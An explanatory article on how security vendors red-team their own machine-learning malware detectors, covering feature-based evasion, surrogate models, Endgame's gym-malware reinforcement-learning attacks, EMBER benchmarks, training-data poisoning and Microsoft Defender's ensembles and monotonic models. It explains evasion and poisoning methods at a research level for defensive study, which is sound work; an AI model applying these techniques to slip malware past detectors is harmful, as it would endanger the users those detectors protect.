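# How security vendors attack their own machine-learning detectors

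## How a machine-learning detector works and why a vendor attacks its own

Security products use machine-learning models to separate malicious files, messages, domain names and network connections from harmless ones. Malware writers look for ways to evade these models. Some of the companies that build the models attack their own detector, or a stand-in for it, to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Endgame, Microsoft, Trend Micro, CrowdStrike, Kaspersky, Palo Alto Networks and Google have all published such work. Much of it concerns Windows malware, where the basic ideas are also easiest to explain.

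### From a file to a verdict

A detector is a model that scores an item, such as a file, and flags it when the score passes a threshold. The model's input is a list of numbers that software produces by measuring the file. Each measured property, like the file's size or the presence of a certain string, is called a feature. In static detection, the software takes all of these measurements from the file's contents, without running the file.

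*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of 3.2 million files for training and testing malware models, describes each PE file ("portable executable", the format of Windows programs and libraries) with 2,568 numbers. They cover how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes look, whether any of 76 telling strings or string patterns appears, properties of the digital signature, and which of 88 errors and warnings the file triggers when software tries to parse it. The model learns its own rule for turning these numbers into a score by training on files already labeled malicious or harmless.

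A product usually combines more than one such model with other detection methods. The roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with many engines at once, use signatures (patterns that match known threats), hand-made heuristics and machine learning, according to Joyce and colleagues. Another layer may catch a file that fools the model, but the layers together can still miss malware. The dataset from Joyce and colleagues includes 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal flagged at first, but that enough products flagged at least 30 days later for the files to be labeled malicious.

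### Why the threshold is strict

Two rates describe how well a detector does at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of malicious items it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones on an ordinary computer, so even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. For example, suppose a detector scans a million harmless files and 100 malicious ones. A strict setting with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 might catch 60 of the malicious files and raise 10 false alarms. Loosening the rate to 1 in 100 might catch 30 more, but it would raise 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred alarms would be real.

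Those rates are realistic. In a 2021 article on attacking a neural network similar to the one in its product, Kaspersky set the threshold at 1 false positive in 100,000 and detected about 60% of the malware in its test collection. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018), a study led from the security company Endgame, attacked a model with about 90% detection at a 1% false positive rate. The models differ in much besides the threshold, so comparing them gives only a rough sense of the trade-off between detection and false positives. Outside testers also push vendors toward low false positive rates. AV-Comparatives' *Spotlight on security* explains that the organisation has counted false alarms since August 2008 so that no product can reach a high protection score by flagging everything.

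Anderson and colleagues point out that a conservative threshold leaves room for evasion. Malware that scores just above a high threshold needs only a small drop in its score to avoid detection.

### How harmless content lowers a score

A made-up detector with three features shows the push. It adds up a weighted sum and flags any file that scores 5 or more.

| Feature | Weight | Original malware | After the change |
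|---|---|---|---|
| Functions for writing into another program's memory | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Contains a command to download and run a file (1 = yes) | +3 | 1 | 1 |
| Menu labels typical of office software | −0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| **Score** | | **6.5** | **4.5** |

The attacker has removed nothing. Four menu labels that no user will ever see take the score from 6.5 to 4.5, and the file passes. With a threshold of 3 the same trick would have needed eight extra labels. The weakness sits in the negative weight: harmless programs often contain menu labels, so the model learned to treat them as evidence of innocence, although any malware author can paste them in. (A monotonic model, whose score can never fall when someone adds content, rules out this particular trick.)

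The altered file is an adversarial sample, a malicious item changed so that the detector classifies it as harmless. The usual measure of an attack is its evasion rate, the share of originally detected items that the detector misses after they are altered.

The same move also works against real detectors. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) tested a research detector that examines only a program's imports, the Windows functions it lists as needed from the system.

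The detector, which examined only a program's imports, caught 87.5% of the malware in the test. After the attack added 20 imports to each sample and removed none, it caught 30%. On real files sent to VirusTotal, the number of engines that raised an alarm fell by 54.5% on average. The VirusTotal figure is more informative, because the dataset had only 3,799 programs and a detector limited to imports is easy to evade.

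### What the attacker can see

How an attacker finds the right content to add depends on what the attacker knows. The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks into three types. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system; in a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge beyond the answers to queries; gray-box attacks fall in between. In malware detection, a gray-box attacker typically knows the features but not the model's weights.

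Kaspersky ties each level to a way of building the product:

- A model that runs on the customer's machine invites a white-box attack. Anyone who buys the product can take the software apart and extract the model, as outside researchers did with the antivirus product Cylance.
- When the customer's machine computes the features and sends them to a model in the cloud, the attack is gray-box. The attacker can study the code that measures the file, and can scan any file to learn the verdict, but the weights stay on the vendor's servers.
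- When the vendor receives the whole file and does everything on its own side, only a black-box attack is left.

The last arrangement protects the model best, but vendors can't use it for every file because of the volume of traffic and legal limits on collecting users' files.

It also doesn't make a detector safe. An attacker who sees the score can try a change, check whether the score drops, and keep what helps. The search is harder when the attacker sees only a yes or no, but it can still work. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a program to do it by trial and error and reached a mean success rate of 78.8% across seven Android malware detectors. Anderson and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who sees only scores, but that attacker is black-box by the definitions above.

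### Why the altered malware must still run

An attack on an image classifier usually has to be subtle, because a person may look at the picture. An attacker can add a great deal to a malware file because, as *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes, the victim will not inspect the bytes. But the program must still work, and *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) warns that changing a single byte can alter what a program does or stop it from running. Attackers therefore restrict themselves to functionality-preserving changes, which leave the malware working as before, such as adding bytes at the end of the file or a section that the program never uses.

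In the toy detector, the quickest way to a low score is to change the first feature from 2 to 0, which brings the original malware down to 2.5. Making that change in the file means deleting the functions the malware uses to do its work. Many impressive results should be checked for this problem.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formally distinguish feature-space attacks from problem-space attacks in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. If *z* is a file and *φ(z)* is its feature vector, a feature-space attacker looks for a change *δ* such that the model classifies *φ(z) + δ* as harmless. A problem-space attacker looks for a transformation *T* such that the file *T(z)* still works and the model classifies *φ(T(z))* as harmless. An attacker cannot simply compute *δ* and convert it into *T*, because for software *φ* has no inverse. Different files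 can share a vector, and some vectors belong to no valid program.

Every edit to an actual file also changes features the attacker did not target. Pasting in menu labels, for example, makes the file longer and shifts its byte counts, and a detector that measures those may raise the score again. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. They also ask attackers to specify four things: which changes the attack can make, how it checks that the file's behaviour survives, whether the result looks plausible to a person, and whether simple cleaning, such as removing dead code, would undo it.

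Tests most often skimp on checking that the altered malware still works. No general procedure can prove that two programs behave alike, so researchers have to run the altered file and compare its behavior with the original's, which is slow for thousands of samples but worth doing. Anderson and colleagues used only changes that should have been harmless to the program, then ran ten of their evasive files in a virtual machine. Eight worked properly. Ten files are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that supposedly harmless changes can break a program. An evasion rate measured on feature vectors alone is even weaker evidence, because the altered vectors may not correspond to any working malware.

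### Surrogate models

An attacker who cannot get the target's weights can train a surrogate model to imitate the target and attack that instead. The attacker collects files, labels them, often by asking the target for its verdicts, and trains a model on them. This gives the attacker full white-box access to the surrogate. Surrogates in the research literature usually share the target's features but have a smaller training set or a different architecture, according to *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026). This corresponds to the gray-box case, in which the attacker has recovered the feature code from the customer's machine and lacks only the model. Vendors also use surrogates, because they can experiment on them without disturbing customers and publish the work without revealing the product's model.

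### Transfer

The surrogate is useful only if adversarial samples made against it also fool the target, which is called transfer. Transfer happens because models trained on similar data for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between malicious and harmless inputs. NIST reports that it depends mainly on the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity.

Attacks transfer to commercial products, but only partially. *PhantomCall* (2026) altered Windows malware to evade two research models, then scanned 5,029 of the files with antivirus engines freshly installed in April 2026. Three commercial engines let through 14–18% of them. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that most of ten leading antivirus products detected the samples well, some did less well, and certain other engines on VirusTotal missed many of the samples fairly consistently.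 Both results are for whole engines, with signatures and heuristics switched on, so they are weak evidence of how the machine-learning part would have done alone.

### Adversarial training

The most direct fix is adversarial training, or retraining a detector on adversarial samples with their correct labels. In the toy example, the vendor would add malware stuffed with menu labels to the training set and mark it malicious. Retraining would move the weight on menu labels from −0.5 toward zero, because they would now be weak evidence that a file is harmless.

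Some harmless programs score low because of those same labels, however, and would now score higher. NIST lists lower accuracy on unaltered data as a usual drawback, along with the extra work of generating new samples throughout training. Even a slight loss of accuracy can keep a vendor that tolerates one false alarm in 100,000 from shipping the retrained model. The choice of attack also matters, because a model retrained on samples from one attack may remain vulnerable to another. Training on stronger attacks tends to produce more resilient models. McFadden and colleagues found that training on samples from their own attack gave detectors more general robustness than training on samples from earlier attacks. A fair test of a retrained model therefore includes a new attack, preferably using a method that wasn't used in the retraining, and a report of the false positive rate.

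### What counts as an in-house test

An in-house test is an attack on a vendor's own detector, or on a stand-in for it, by the vendor's staff or with the vendor's consent. Catalogues of attacks do not always separate in-house tests from other attacks. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes new case studies in ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, as based on either real attacks or realistic exercises. In one passage, NIST lists both Palo Alto Networks' attacks on detectors of malicious traffic and domain names and an attack by researchers on the email protection of Proofpoint, another security company. The researchers trained a surrogate model and used what they learned from it to evade the real system.

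When outsiders bypass a product on sale, they show that it failed, at least on that day and in that configuration. They seldom know why it failed, and they cannot fix it. A vendor's own team can inspect the model, retrain it, and measure how many false alarms the fix adds on realistic data. But the team also chooses the target, and if it attacks a copy of the model, a high evasion rate may not hold for the product, which has other layers of defense.

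Anderson and colleagues give two practical reasons for vendors to run such tests: to map a detector's weaknesses automatically and to produce working samples for adversarial training. They released their tool partly so that researchers at other companies could use it on their own models. Publishing lets others check and improve a method, and a security company's reputation presumably doesn't suffer when the company finds the weakness itself.

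Vendors also have a reason to keep these tests private, and Kaspersky has explained it publicly. *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes a test on a Kaspersky model that holds back suspicious email. The test used poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, rather than evasion. Kaspersky's staff planted fake spam whose technical headers imitated those of a chosen company, so that the retrained model would quarantine the company's genuine mail. When the fakes carried a timestamp matching the day of the model's release, 0.1% of the training data was enough, and the standard quality measures did not change. To plan this attack, an attacker needs to know which features the model uses and where its training data comes from. Kaspersky concluded that companies should take extreme care in disclosing either the training or the architecture of their models. A company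 that follows this advice will keep most of its tests private, so the public will see only the tests it chooses to publish.

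## Endgame's open environments for evading malware detectors

Endgame's data scientists began with domain names rather than files. Malware has to reach its operator's server, and a fixed address is easy to block. Many malware families therefore use a domain generation algorithm (DGA), which computes hundreds to tens of thousands of new domain names a day from a shared seed. Defenders have to block all of these domains because the operator needs to register only one.

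Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar (2016), in *DeepDGA*, trained two neural networks against each other, one to generate domain names and one to detect the generated names. They first trained a single network to compress and rebuild the domain names of the million most popular websites, then used the compressing half as the detector and the rebuilding half as the generator. In each round, the detector learned to tell real names from generated ones, and then the generator learned to get its names past the detector. After three rounds, further training made little difference.

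The researchers then tested the names on a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that uses hand-made features, such as a name's length and its ratio of vowels to consonants. It detected 48% of the DeepDGA names, compared with at least 85% of the names from each of ten existing malware families. The forest's training set included other DeepDGA names, so the 48% mostly measures how closely the names resemble real ones, and is weaker evidence of how well they transfer to a model that wasn't trained on any.

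Training on the DeepDGA names improved detection only slightly. For each of the ten malware families, the researchers trained the random forest on the other nine, with and without 10,000 DeepDGA names, and tested it on the missing family at a 1% false positive rate. Detection rose for four families, fell for two and stayed the same for four. The largest gain was four percentage points. The paper gives average detection rates of 68% without the added names and 70% with them, although the unweighted mean of the ten listed rates rises from 82% to 83%. Anderson and colleagues also warned that the generator is designed to imitate real domain names, so careless training on its output could raise the false positive rate.

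### gym-malware turns evasion into a game

Altered malware must still run, whereas a domain name can be any string of permitted characters. Endgame and researchers from the University of Virginia therefore built gym-malware, which alters real Windows files using only changes that preserve how the files work, and released the code in 2017. The tool is named after OpenAI Gym, a standard interface for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The Register's *In the red corner* (2017) reported that the researchers chose Gym hoping that more developers would join the search for adversarial samples.

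Anderson and colleagues described the method most fully in their 2018 paper. Each game starts with one malware file that the detector flags. The agent receives a state, rather than the raw bytes. The state is a list of 2,350 numbers that describe the file's headers, sections, imported and exported functions, readable strings and byte values.

The agent then picks a change to the file from a short list. It can add an import that the program never uses, rename a section or add an unused one, append bytes, remove the digital signature, or pack the file (compress it so that it unpacks itself when it runs). The agent chooses only the kind of change. If it chooses to rename a section, the software draws the new name at random from names found in harmless files.

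After each change, the detector classifies the file again. The agent receives a reward of 10 if the file now passes as harmless, which ends the game, and 0 if the detector still flags it. The game also ends after ten unsuccessful changes, and the attack on that file fails.

Most changes earn nothing, so the agent has to learn which of them lead to a reward later. It does this by estimating a value *Q(s, a)* for taking action *a* in state *s*, namely the expected sum

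*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the immediate reward, *r*₁ is the reward after the next change, and so on. The discount *γ* lies between 0 and 1. With a *γ* of 0.9, for example, a change that leads to evasion two steps later is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The agent picks high-value changes more often but keeps trying others.

Anderson and colleagues allowed each agent 50,000 changes in total during training. They kept the games short for two reasons. In a long game, it is hard to tell which change caused a success. Their early agents also learned to beat the model by adding section after section, but a file with dozens of empty sections has an obvious signature.

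### The target was a stand-in

The agents attacked a gradient-boosted decision tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers trained it on 100,000 malicious and harmless files and released it with the code.

Endgame's product used MalwareScore, a different model from the one the company released. AI Council's *Engineering Lessons Learned by Data Scientists in Growing MalwareScore*, a talk abstract, traces MalwareScore from competition code written in 2015 to a production model on customers' workstations. The released model presumably had something in common with MalwareScore, since the same company built both, but its evasion rates don't apply to the product.

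The stand-in detector also made the agent's task easier, because Anderson and colleagues trained it on the same features that make up the agent's state. The agent could therefore see how each change altered the detector's inputs. The researchers call the attack black-box because the detector returns only a yes or no, but the agent's access was closer to gray-box, and they expected it to produce better results than a real attacker would get.

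### The agent barely beat random changes

The researchers trained four agents on four collections of malware and tested each on 200 files that neither the agent nor the detector had seen. As a baseline, they made up to ten randomly chosen changes to each file. The last two columns give the median number of changes in the attacks that succeeded.

| Malware collection | Evasion rate, agent | Evasion rate, random | Changes needed, agent | Changes needed, random |
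|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusShare (mixed malware) | 24% | 23% | 2 | 2 |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Virut (one malware family) | 10% | 9% | 4 | 5.5 |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% | 1.5 | 2.5 |

On 200 files, gaps of one and three percentage points amount to two and six files, differences that chance can easily produce. The agent did better in all four collections and needed fewer changes in three of them, so it may have learned something. But nearly all of the evasion came from the list of available changes rather than from how the agent chose among them.

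Two things may explain why it learned so little. Only 1.2% to 4.9% of the changes made in training ended in evasion, which left few successes to learn from. The random details of each change also added noise, because the same choice could work once and fail the next time.

Random changes are an easy way for a vendor to find many of the same weaknesses the agent finds, but they also let an attacker find them without machine learning. Packing was the most common successful change in three of the four collections, for both the agent and the random baseline, so a vendor improving the model can start there.

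### How the 2017 results differ

*Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2017) had already presented the method at the Black Hat security conference, using a different agent against a weaker target. The table compares that white paper with the 2018 paper. ROC AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen malicious file above a randomly chosen harmless one.

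| | 2017 white paper | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Target's ROC AUC | 0.96 | 0.993 |
| Changes allowed per file | 20 | 10 |
| Training budget | Up to 100,000 files | 50,000 changes |
| Evasion rate, random changes | 13% | 9–23% |
| Evasion rate, agent sees yes or no | 16% | 10–24% |
| Evasion rate, agent sees the score | 14% | Not tested |
| Altered files that ran properly | No check reported | 8 of 10 |

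Too much changed between the two versions to tell from the evasion rates whether the better model was harder to evade. The white paper describes its target as a "toy model" and its results as modest. In both versions, the agent did only slightly better than chance.

The 2017 agent did worse when it could see the detector's score, even though a score carries more information than a yes or no. Anderson and colleagues suggested that small rewards for small drops in the score made the agent short-sighted. The gap is only four files in 200, so it may be due to chance. In the slides for the talk, *Bot Vs Bot Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection*, Anderson (2017) still advised vendors to limit the exposure of scores because they make attacks easier. The white paper cites better evidence for this advice from another attack, which used the score to evade a detector of malicious PDF files every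 time.

The slides also show that the results of such small tests are unstable. They report an evasion rate of 5% for Virut, while the 2018 paper reports 10%.

### The altered files on VirusTotal

The researchers uploaded the files to VirusTotal to see whether they would also get past commercial engines. The 2017 white paper tested only twenty files, and the median number of engines that flagged a file fell from 31 of 63 to 18. The 2018 paper repeated the test with more files, including some with random changes. Its table gives the median number of engines, out of 65, that flagged a file before and after modification.

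| Malware collection | Before and after, agent | Before and after, random |
|---|---|---|
| VirusShare | 54 → 26 | 54 → 16 |
| Ransomware | 52.5 → 16.5 | 44.5 → 9.5 |
| Virut | 57 → 25 | 56.5 → 20 |
| BrowseFox | 49 → 18 | 49 → 21 |

These drops are much larger than expected from the evasion rates against the research model. Anderson and colleagues caution that VirusTotal does not run the vendors' full detection platforms. They conclude only that evading a fairly simple model may also help to evade commercial products.

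Even that conclusion overstates the agent's contribution. Random changes reduced detections more than the agent did for VirusShare and Virut, and about as much for the other two collections. The agent had trained against one model, and what it learned did not clearly help against the others. Many engines handled edited files badly. Some of the drop may not reflect failures, because an engine that ignores a file too damaged to run hasn't missed a threat.

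A later tool called AMG showed the same pattern more clearly. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* quotes results from AMG's developers, in which the trained agent evaded one research model 53.84% of the time but commercial engines only 2.31% of the time on average. Random changes evaded the commercial engines 11.65% of the time.

### The retraining test and its flaws

Endgame's stated purpose was to harden detectors, so the retraining test matters more than the evasion rates. Anderson and colleagues took the 1,543 evasive ransomware files the agent had found during training, added them to the detector's 100,000 training files and retrained it. They ran the same agent against the 200 held-out ransomware files again, and its evasion rate fell from 12% to 8%, a drop of about eight files.

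This test was easy for the retrained model because the agent had trained only against the old one. A persistent attacker would also practice against the new model. The paper gives no false positive rate after retraining, so readers can't tell whether the improvement came with more false alarms.

The researchers found two problems when they inspected the files. One was the breakage already mentioned. Only eight of the ten evasive files they checked ran properly. The editing library, LIEF, reads a program's structure and writes it back, which goes wrong when the program uses the file format in unusual ways. Some malware deliberately breaks the format's rules in ways that Windows accepts but LIEF can't handle. The researchers suggested starting only with malware that LIEF can read correctly, which would reduce the breakage but leave out some of the trickier files.

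Broken files inflate the evasion rate and make poor training data. A detector trained on them uses some of its capacity on files that cannot do harm.

The other, less obvious problem is that LIEF leaves traces in the files it edits, such as unusual section names, and the detector reads section names. All 1,543 added files had passed through LIEF and were labeled malicious, so the retrained model could have learned to recognize LIEF's traces instead of malware. Anderson and colleagues warned that vendors could inadvertently poison their own training data this way.

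The test doesn't show whether the model learned to recognize modified malware or only the marks that LIEF, the editing library, leaves in files. The agent used LIEF to edit both the training files and the held-out files, so the model would have done better on the test in either case. A model that had learned only LIEF's marks would be no better against an attacker who used another tool, and it might raise a false alarm on a harmless program that someone had edited with LIEF.

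A vendor can use two fairly simple controls. It can pass harmless files through the same editor and add them to the training set labelled "harmless", so that the editor's marks no longer predict malware. It can also test the retrained model on malware altered with a different tool. The 2018 paper did neither, and left the matter to future work with a strong warning to other researchers.

Even without fingerprints, adversarial training can make a model less robust to attacks other than the one used in training, because the hardened model is biased toward one kind of change (Tsingenopoulos, 2024). The drop from 12% to 8% therefore suggests only that retraining has some effect against a repeat of the same attack.

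### EMBER gives everyone the same target

In 2018 Endgame also released a much larger dataset and a stronger model. In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) published features from 1.1 million PE files, 900,000 for training and 200,000 for testing. Copyright prevented them from sharing the harmless programs, so they released the features and a hash (a unique identifier) for each file. They listed research on attacks and defenses among the intended uses.

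The accompanying model was another set of gradient-boosted trees, trained with default settings. It detected about 93% of the test malware at a false positive rate below 0.1%, and more than 98% at a rate below 1%. The researchers also trained MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, on the same files, and it performed slightly worse than the trees.

Those rates overstate the model's accuracy. To be sure of the labels, Anderson and Roth counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 vendors on VirusTotal flagged it, and as harmless only if none did. This left out the doubtful files that are hardest for detectors to classify, so they called the dataset relatively "easy".

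EMBER became a standard benchmark. Joyce and colleagues, who include EMBER's two creators, count more than 600 citations and classify about 18% of the citing papers as offensive research, such as malware evasion. A shared target makes attacks easier to compare, but it also lets researchers keep attacking a 2018 model long after malware has changed.

Bobby Filar, who had worked on both DeepDGA and gym-malware, later rebuilt the environment around EMBER and MalConv as a tool named malware_rl. He explains in its documentation, *Malware Bypass Research using Reinforcement Learning*, that gym-malware was no longer maintained and depended on an outdated version of LIEF. The new tool can also paste in data and strings from harmless programs. An agent that chose changes at random, with no learning, evaded EMBER on 89.2% of 250 files and MalConv on 88.5%.

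That is far above the 9% to 23% that random changes achieved in gym-malware. The pasted harmless content and the different target are more likely causes than the higher limit on changes, which rose from ten per file to 50. The higher limit probably explains little of the increase against EMBER, where attempts averaged 8.2 changes. If that average includes the failures, which ran to the limit of 50, the successful attacks needed only about three changes each.

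The 89.2% was also reported without a check that the altered files still run. The documentation describes the changes as non-breaking, but one alters the header field that specifies which type of processor a program is for. A wrong value there can stop Windows from loading the file.

### EMBER2024 and malware that evades on its own

Joyce and colleagues released the successor dataset in 2025. By then Anderson was at Cisco and Phil Roth, his co-author on EMBER, was at CrowdStrike. The new feature code reads files with the pefile library instead of LIEF. According to a CrowdStrike post about its part in the project, the 2018 features require LIEF 0.9.0, which needs a version of Python that is no longer supported. Joyce and colleagues also cut the number of features devoted to section names. That should make it harder for a model to learn traces like those LIEF left, although they don't give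 this as their reason.

The more important addition is the challenge set of malware that every engine on VirusTotal initially missed. No research tool altered these files for the dataset, so they avoid the problem of tool fingerprints. They test a detector against malware that got past real products, but not against an attacker who adapts to that particular detector.

The standard EMBER2024 model, which the team trained on ordinary malware, did badly on the challenge set. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.997 on the ordinary test set and 0.572 on the challenge set. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model finds most of the malware with few false alarms. Part of the drop comes from the different proportions of malware in the two sets. The challenge set mixes a few thousand malicious files with about 300,000 harmless ones, while the ordinary test set has equal numbers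 of each.

In another test, the team mixed 2,709 files from malware families absent from the training data with the same harmless files. Malicious files were even rarer in this mix, but the model scored 0.899. The imbalance therefore can't explain most of the drop to 0.572. The files that had evaded antivirus engines were much harder to detect for a model that had played no part in selecting them.

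### A 98% evasion rate in 2026

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, by David Košťál and Martin Jureček of the Czech Technical University in Prague, reports an even higher evasion rate against EMBER than malware_rl's. In one collection, the EMBER model detected 18,750 malware files, and 18,441 of them (98.35%) evaded it after alteration. In a second collection, the rate was 92.20%.

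These figures combine the best results of several tools. Košťál and Jureček ran five generators of adversarial samples in six configurations, three of which directly targeted EMBER. For each original file, they generally kept the version with the lowest EMBER score, so a file counted as evasive if any tool succeeded. This is reasonable for building a dataset, but it can overstate how well a single tool works.

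EMBER also performed poorly on unaltered malware. It detected only 42.1% of the malware in the first collection, 44,607 files from an archive of newer threats, while the EMBER2024 model detected 97.6% of the same files. Košťál and Jureček also used a threshold that EMBER's creators had chosen for the 2017 version and did not recheck its false positive rate on the 2018 version they attacked.

The researchers did not check that the altered files still work. Their tools make changes that should preserve a program's behavior, but they acknowledge that the output is sometimes faulty. One tool, Pesidious, returned identical files for hundreds of different inputs, which the researchers then filtered out. Pesidious supplied almost half of the files in the first collection and uses the old gym-malware model as its target, so Endgame's "toy model" was still influencing adversarial samples in 2026.

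The generators did much worse against newer detectors, seldom evading the EMBER2024 model even after Košťál and Jureček retrained one of them to attack it. They conclude that none of the tools could evade advanced detectors within reasonable limits on time and file size. The 98% result shows that the 2018 model is obsolete as a defense, but it is weak evidence about detectors now on sale.

Their retraining experiments are more useful to a vendor. They trained new detectors with EMBER's features and design, mixing altered malware into the training data with varying shares of wrong labels. On the first collection, a detector trained without altered files missed 26.1% of them. Adding correctly labeled altered files generally reduced this rate, but when wrongly labeled files made up 0.5% of the training data, it rose to 92.8%.

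Ordinary quality measures barely changed, so a vendor that checked only those would not have noticed the problem. This is a practical danger because companies often use other detectors to help label new files. If an altered file fools the detector that supplies the label, it enters the training data labeled as harmless.

Fingerprints may also explain such a large jump from so little data. If the generators leave common marks on their output, a model can learn from a few hundred examples to treat those marks as a sign of a harmless file, and then pass every other file that carries them. The same shortcut would make correctly labeled files seem more useful for training than they are, because the training and test files came from the same tools. Košťál and Jureček did not test this explanation.

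### What reached Endgame's product

Endgame openly acknowledged that its own product, MalwareScore, was vulnerable to this kind of attack. When it co-sponsored a public evasion contest in 2019, Endgame pointed out in *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* that MalwareScore was itself a static machine-learning detector. In 2017 slides, Anderson told other companies to attack their own models to find and fix blind spots.

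Neither Endgame nor Elastic, which Endgame joined in October 2019, appears to have said whether MalwareScore changed as a result. Endgame may well have retrained it on evasive files, since its researchers built gym-malware partly to produce them. But the published improvement, from 12% to 8%, applies only to the research model.

Endgame could have run a more direct test. According to *Machine learning model closes critical entry point for cybercriminals*, Endgame's press release for version 3.0 of its platform, an updated MalwareScore ran publicly on VirusTotal, where anyone could submit a file and see the verdict. The company presented this as transparency, though it is somewhat at odds with Anderson's advice to limit the "isolated exposure" of a model. Running the gym-malware files through that engine would have shown how often the product's own model missed them, but both gym-malware papers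 report only totals across all engines.

The press release also describes MalwareScore as one layer among several, alongside tools that look for suspicious behavior and quarantine files.

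## Microsoft Defender's hardened antivirus models

Microsoft has published more about changes to Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, than Endgame did about changes to its own product. *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (Parikh, Stewart and Treit, 2018), presented at the Black Hat conference that August, explained how the Defender team combines many models so that fooling one is not enough. In July 2019 the team also announced models whose scores cannot fall when an attacker adds harmless content to a file.

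Defender runs some models on the user's computer and others on Microsoft's servers. The local models work without a connection, but attackers can test new versions of their malware against them in private until one gets through. To test against the cloud models, they have to send each attempt to Microsoft, which can watch and respond.

Attackers had also tried to corrupt the cloud models' training data. Black Hat's abstract for the talk describes fake reports meant to make malware look harmless. In one campaign, attackers generated traffic to quickly build a good reputation for a digital certificate, which publishers use to sign their programs. The Defender team noticed because its models could not classify an unusually large share of traffic. The attackers had guessed that the models relied on time, traffic and certificates, so the team added models that used other features. It also filtered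 the fake traffic out of the training data.

### A model that combines other models

That repair worked because the added models used different information. A stacked ensemble applies the same idea to every file. Several base models score the file, and another model learns from labeled examples how to combine their scores. In the logistic version, the combined probability that a file is malware is

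*P* = σ(*b* + *a*₁*p*₁ + … + *a*ₖ*p*ₖ), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the base models' probabilities, and training determines the weights *a*₁ to *a*ₖ and the constant *b*. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A Boolean version uses yes-or-no verdicts instead of probabilities.

The ensemble adds little protection if all its base models make the same mistakes. Parikh and colleagues therefore varied the models' features, training algorithms, training data and optimization settings. One base model used more than 10,000 properties of PE files, while another used over six million behavioral features. Others used fuzzy hashes, which are fingerprints that stay similar when a file changes slightly, or data from running the file in an isolated environment.

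Many base models have no verdict on a given file, because a model for PDFs, for example, can't judge a script. The team gave the ensemble extra inputs that mark which verdicts are missing. The talk included the scores for a malicious JavaScript file:

| Model | Probability of malware |
|---|---|
| Fuzzy hash model | 0.06 |
| JavaScript model | 0.52 |
| Model using researchers' hand-made features | 0.64 |
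| One ensemble | 0.27 |
| Another ensemble | 0.91 |

No base model gave a high-confidence verdict, but one of the two ensembles scored the file high enough for it to be classified as malware. The other did not, so how the scores are combined matters a good deal. Ensembles accounted for 12% of Defender's cloud blocks at the time.

### The attacks were simulated inside the ensemble

Parikh and colleagues tested the ensemble by tampering with its inputs, without altering any malware. In one test, they treated a single base model as compromised and changed its output for a growing share of files. They concluded that the ensemble was robust to this at a 1% false positive rate.

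The formula makes this plausible. A probability can fall by at most 1, so an attacker who controls only base model *j* can lower the sum inside σ by at most its weight, *a*ⱼ. An attacker who fools several models can lower it by up to the sum of their weights.

Another test added up to ten fake base models that produced random outputs. The detection rate fell from 96.18% to 95.85%, and the false positive rate rose from 0.87% to 0.91%. The team called the loss negligible, although the share of missed malware rose by about a tenth, from 3.82% to 4.15%. Random noise is also an easy test, because the ensemble learns during training to give little weight to uninformative inputs. An attacker would try to push useful inputs in a chosen direction. The team came closer to that by flipping the values of the ensemble's top two features, but did not claim robustness for that test in its slides.

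The false positive rates in these tests were high for an antivirus product. The talk gives a rate of 0.0001% for one Defender model at a cutoff of 0.90, or one false alarm per million harmless files. The ensemble tests allowed nearly 10,000 times as many, so their results may not hold at a stricter threshold.

Parikh and colleagues also reported that an ensemble detected 92% of the malware in an hour of live data, but some of its inputs had leaked information about the correct label. Filtering out the known leaks reduced detection to 82% and raised the false positive rate from 0.26% to 0.37%.

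The simulations did not include an attack that can mislead many base models at once. An attacker can paste harmless strings into a file to mislead every model that has learned to associate those strings with clean files. Diversity among the models makes this harder, but each model that has learned the association remains vulnerable.

### Scores that cannot fall

A monotonic model removes the weakness within the model itself. Suppose *x* and *x'* are two lists of feature values, and no value in *x'* is lower than the matching value in *x*. A model *f* is monotonic if

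*x*ᵢ ≤ *x'*ᵢ for every feature *i* implies *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x'*).

If every feature records the presence or amount of something, an attacker who only adds things can't lower the score.

Logistic regression has this property when none of its weights is negative. Its score is *f*(*x*) = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*). Going from *x* to *x'* changes the sum inside σ by

*w*₁(*x'*₁ − *x*₁) + … + *w*ₙ(*x'*ₙ − *x*ₙ).

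Every term is a product of two nonnegative numbers, so the sum can't fall. Since σ always rises with its input, the score can't fall either. The constant *b* must be negative, or a model that flags scores of 0.5 or more would flag every file.

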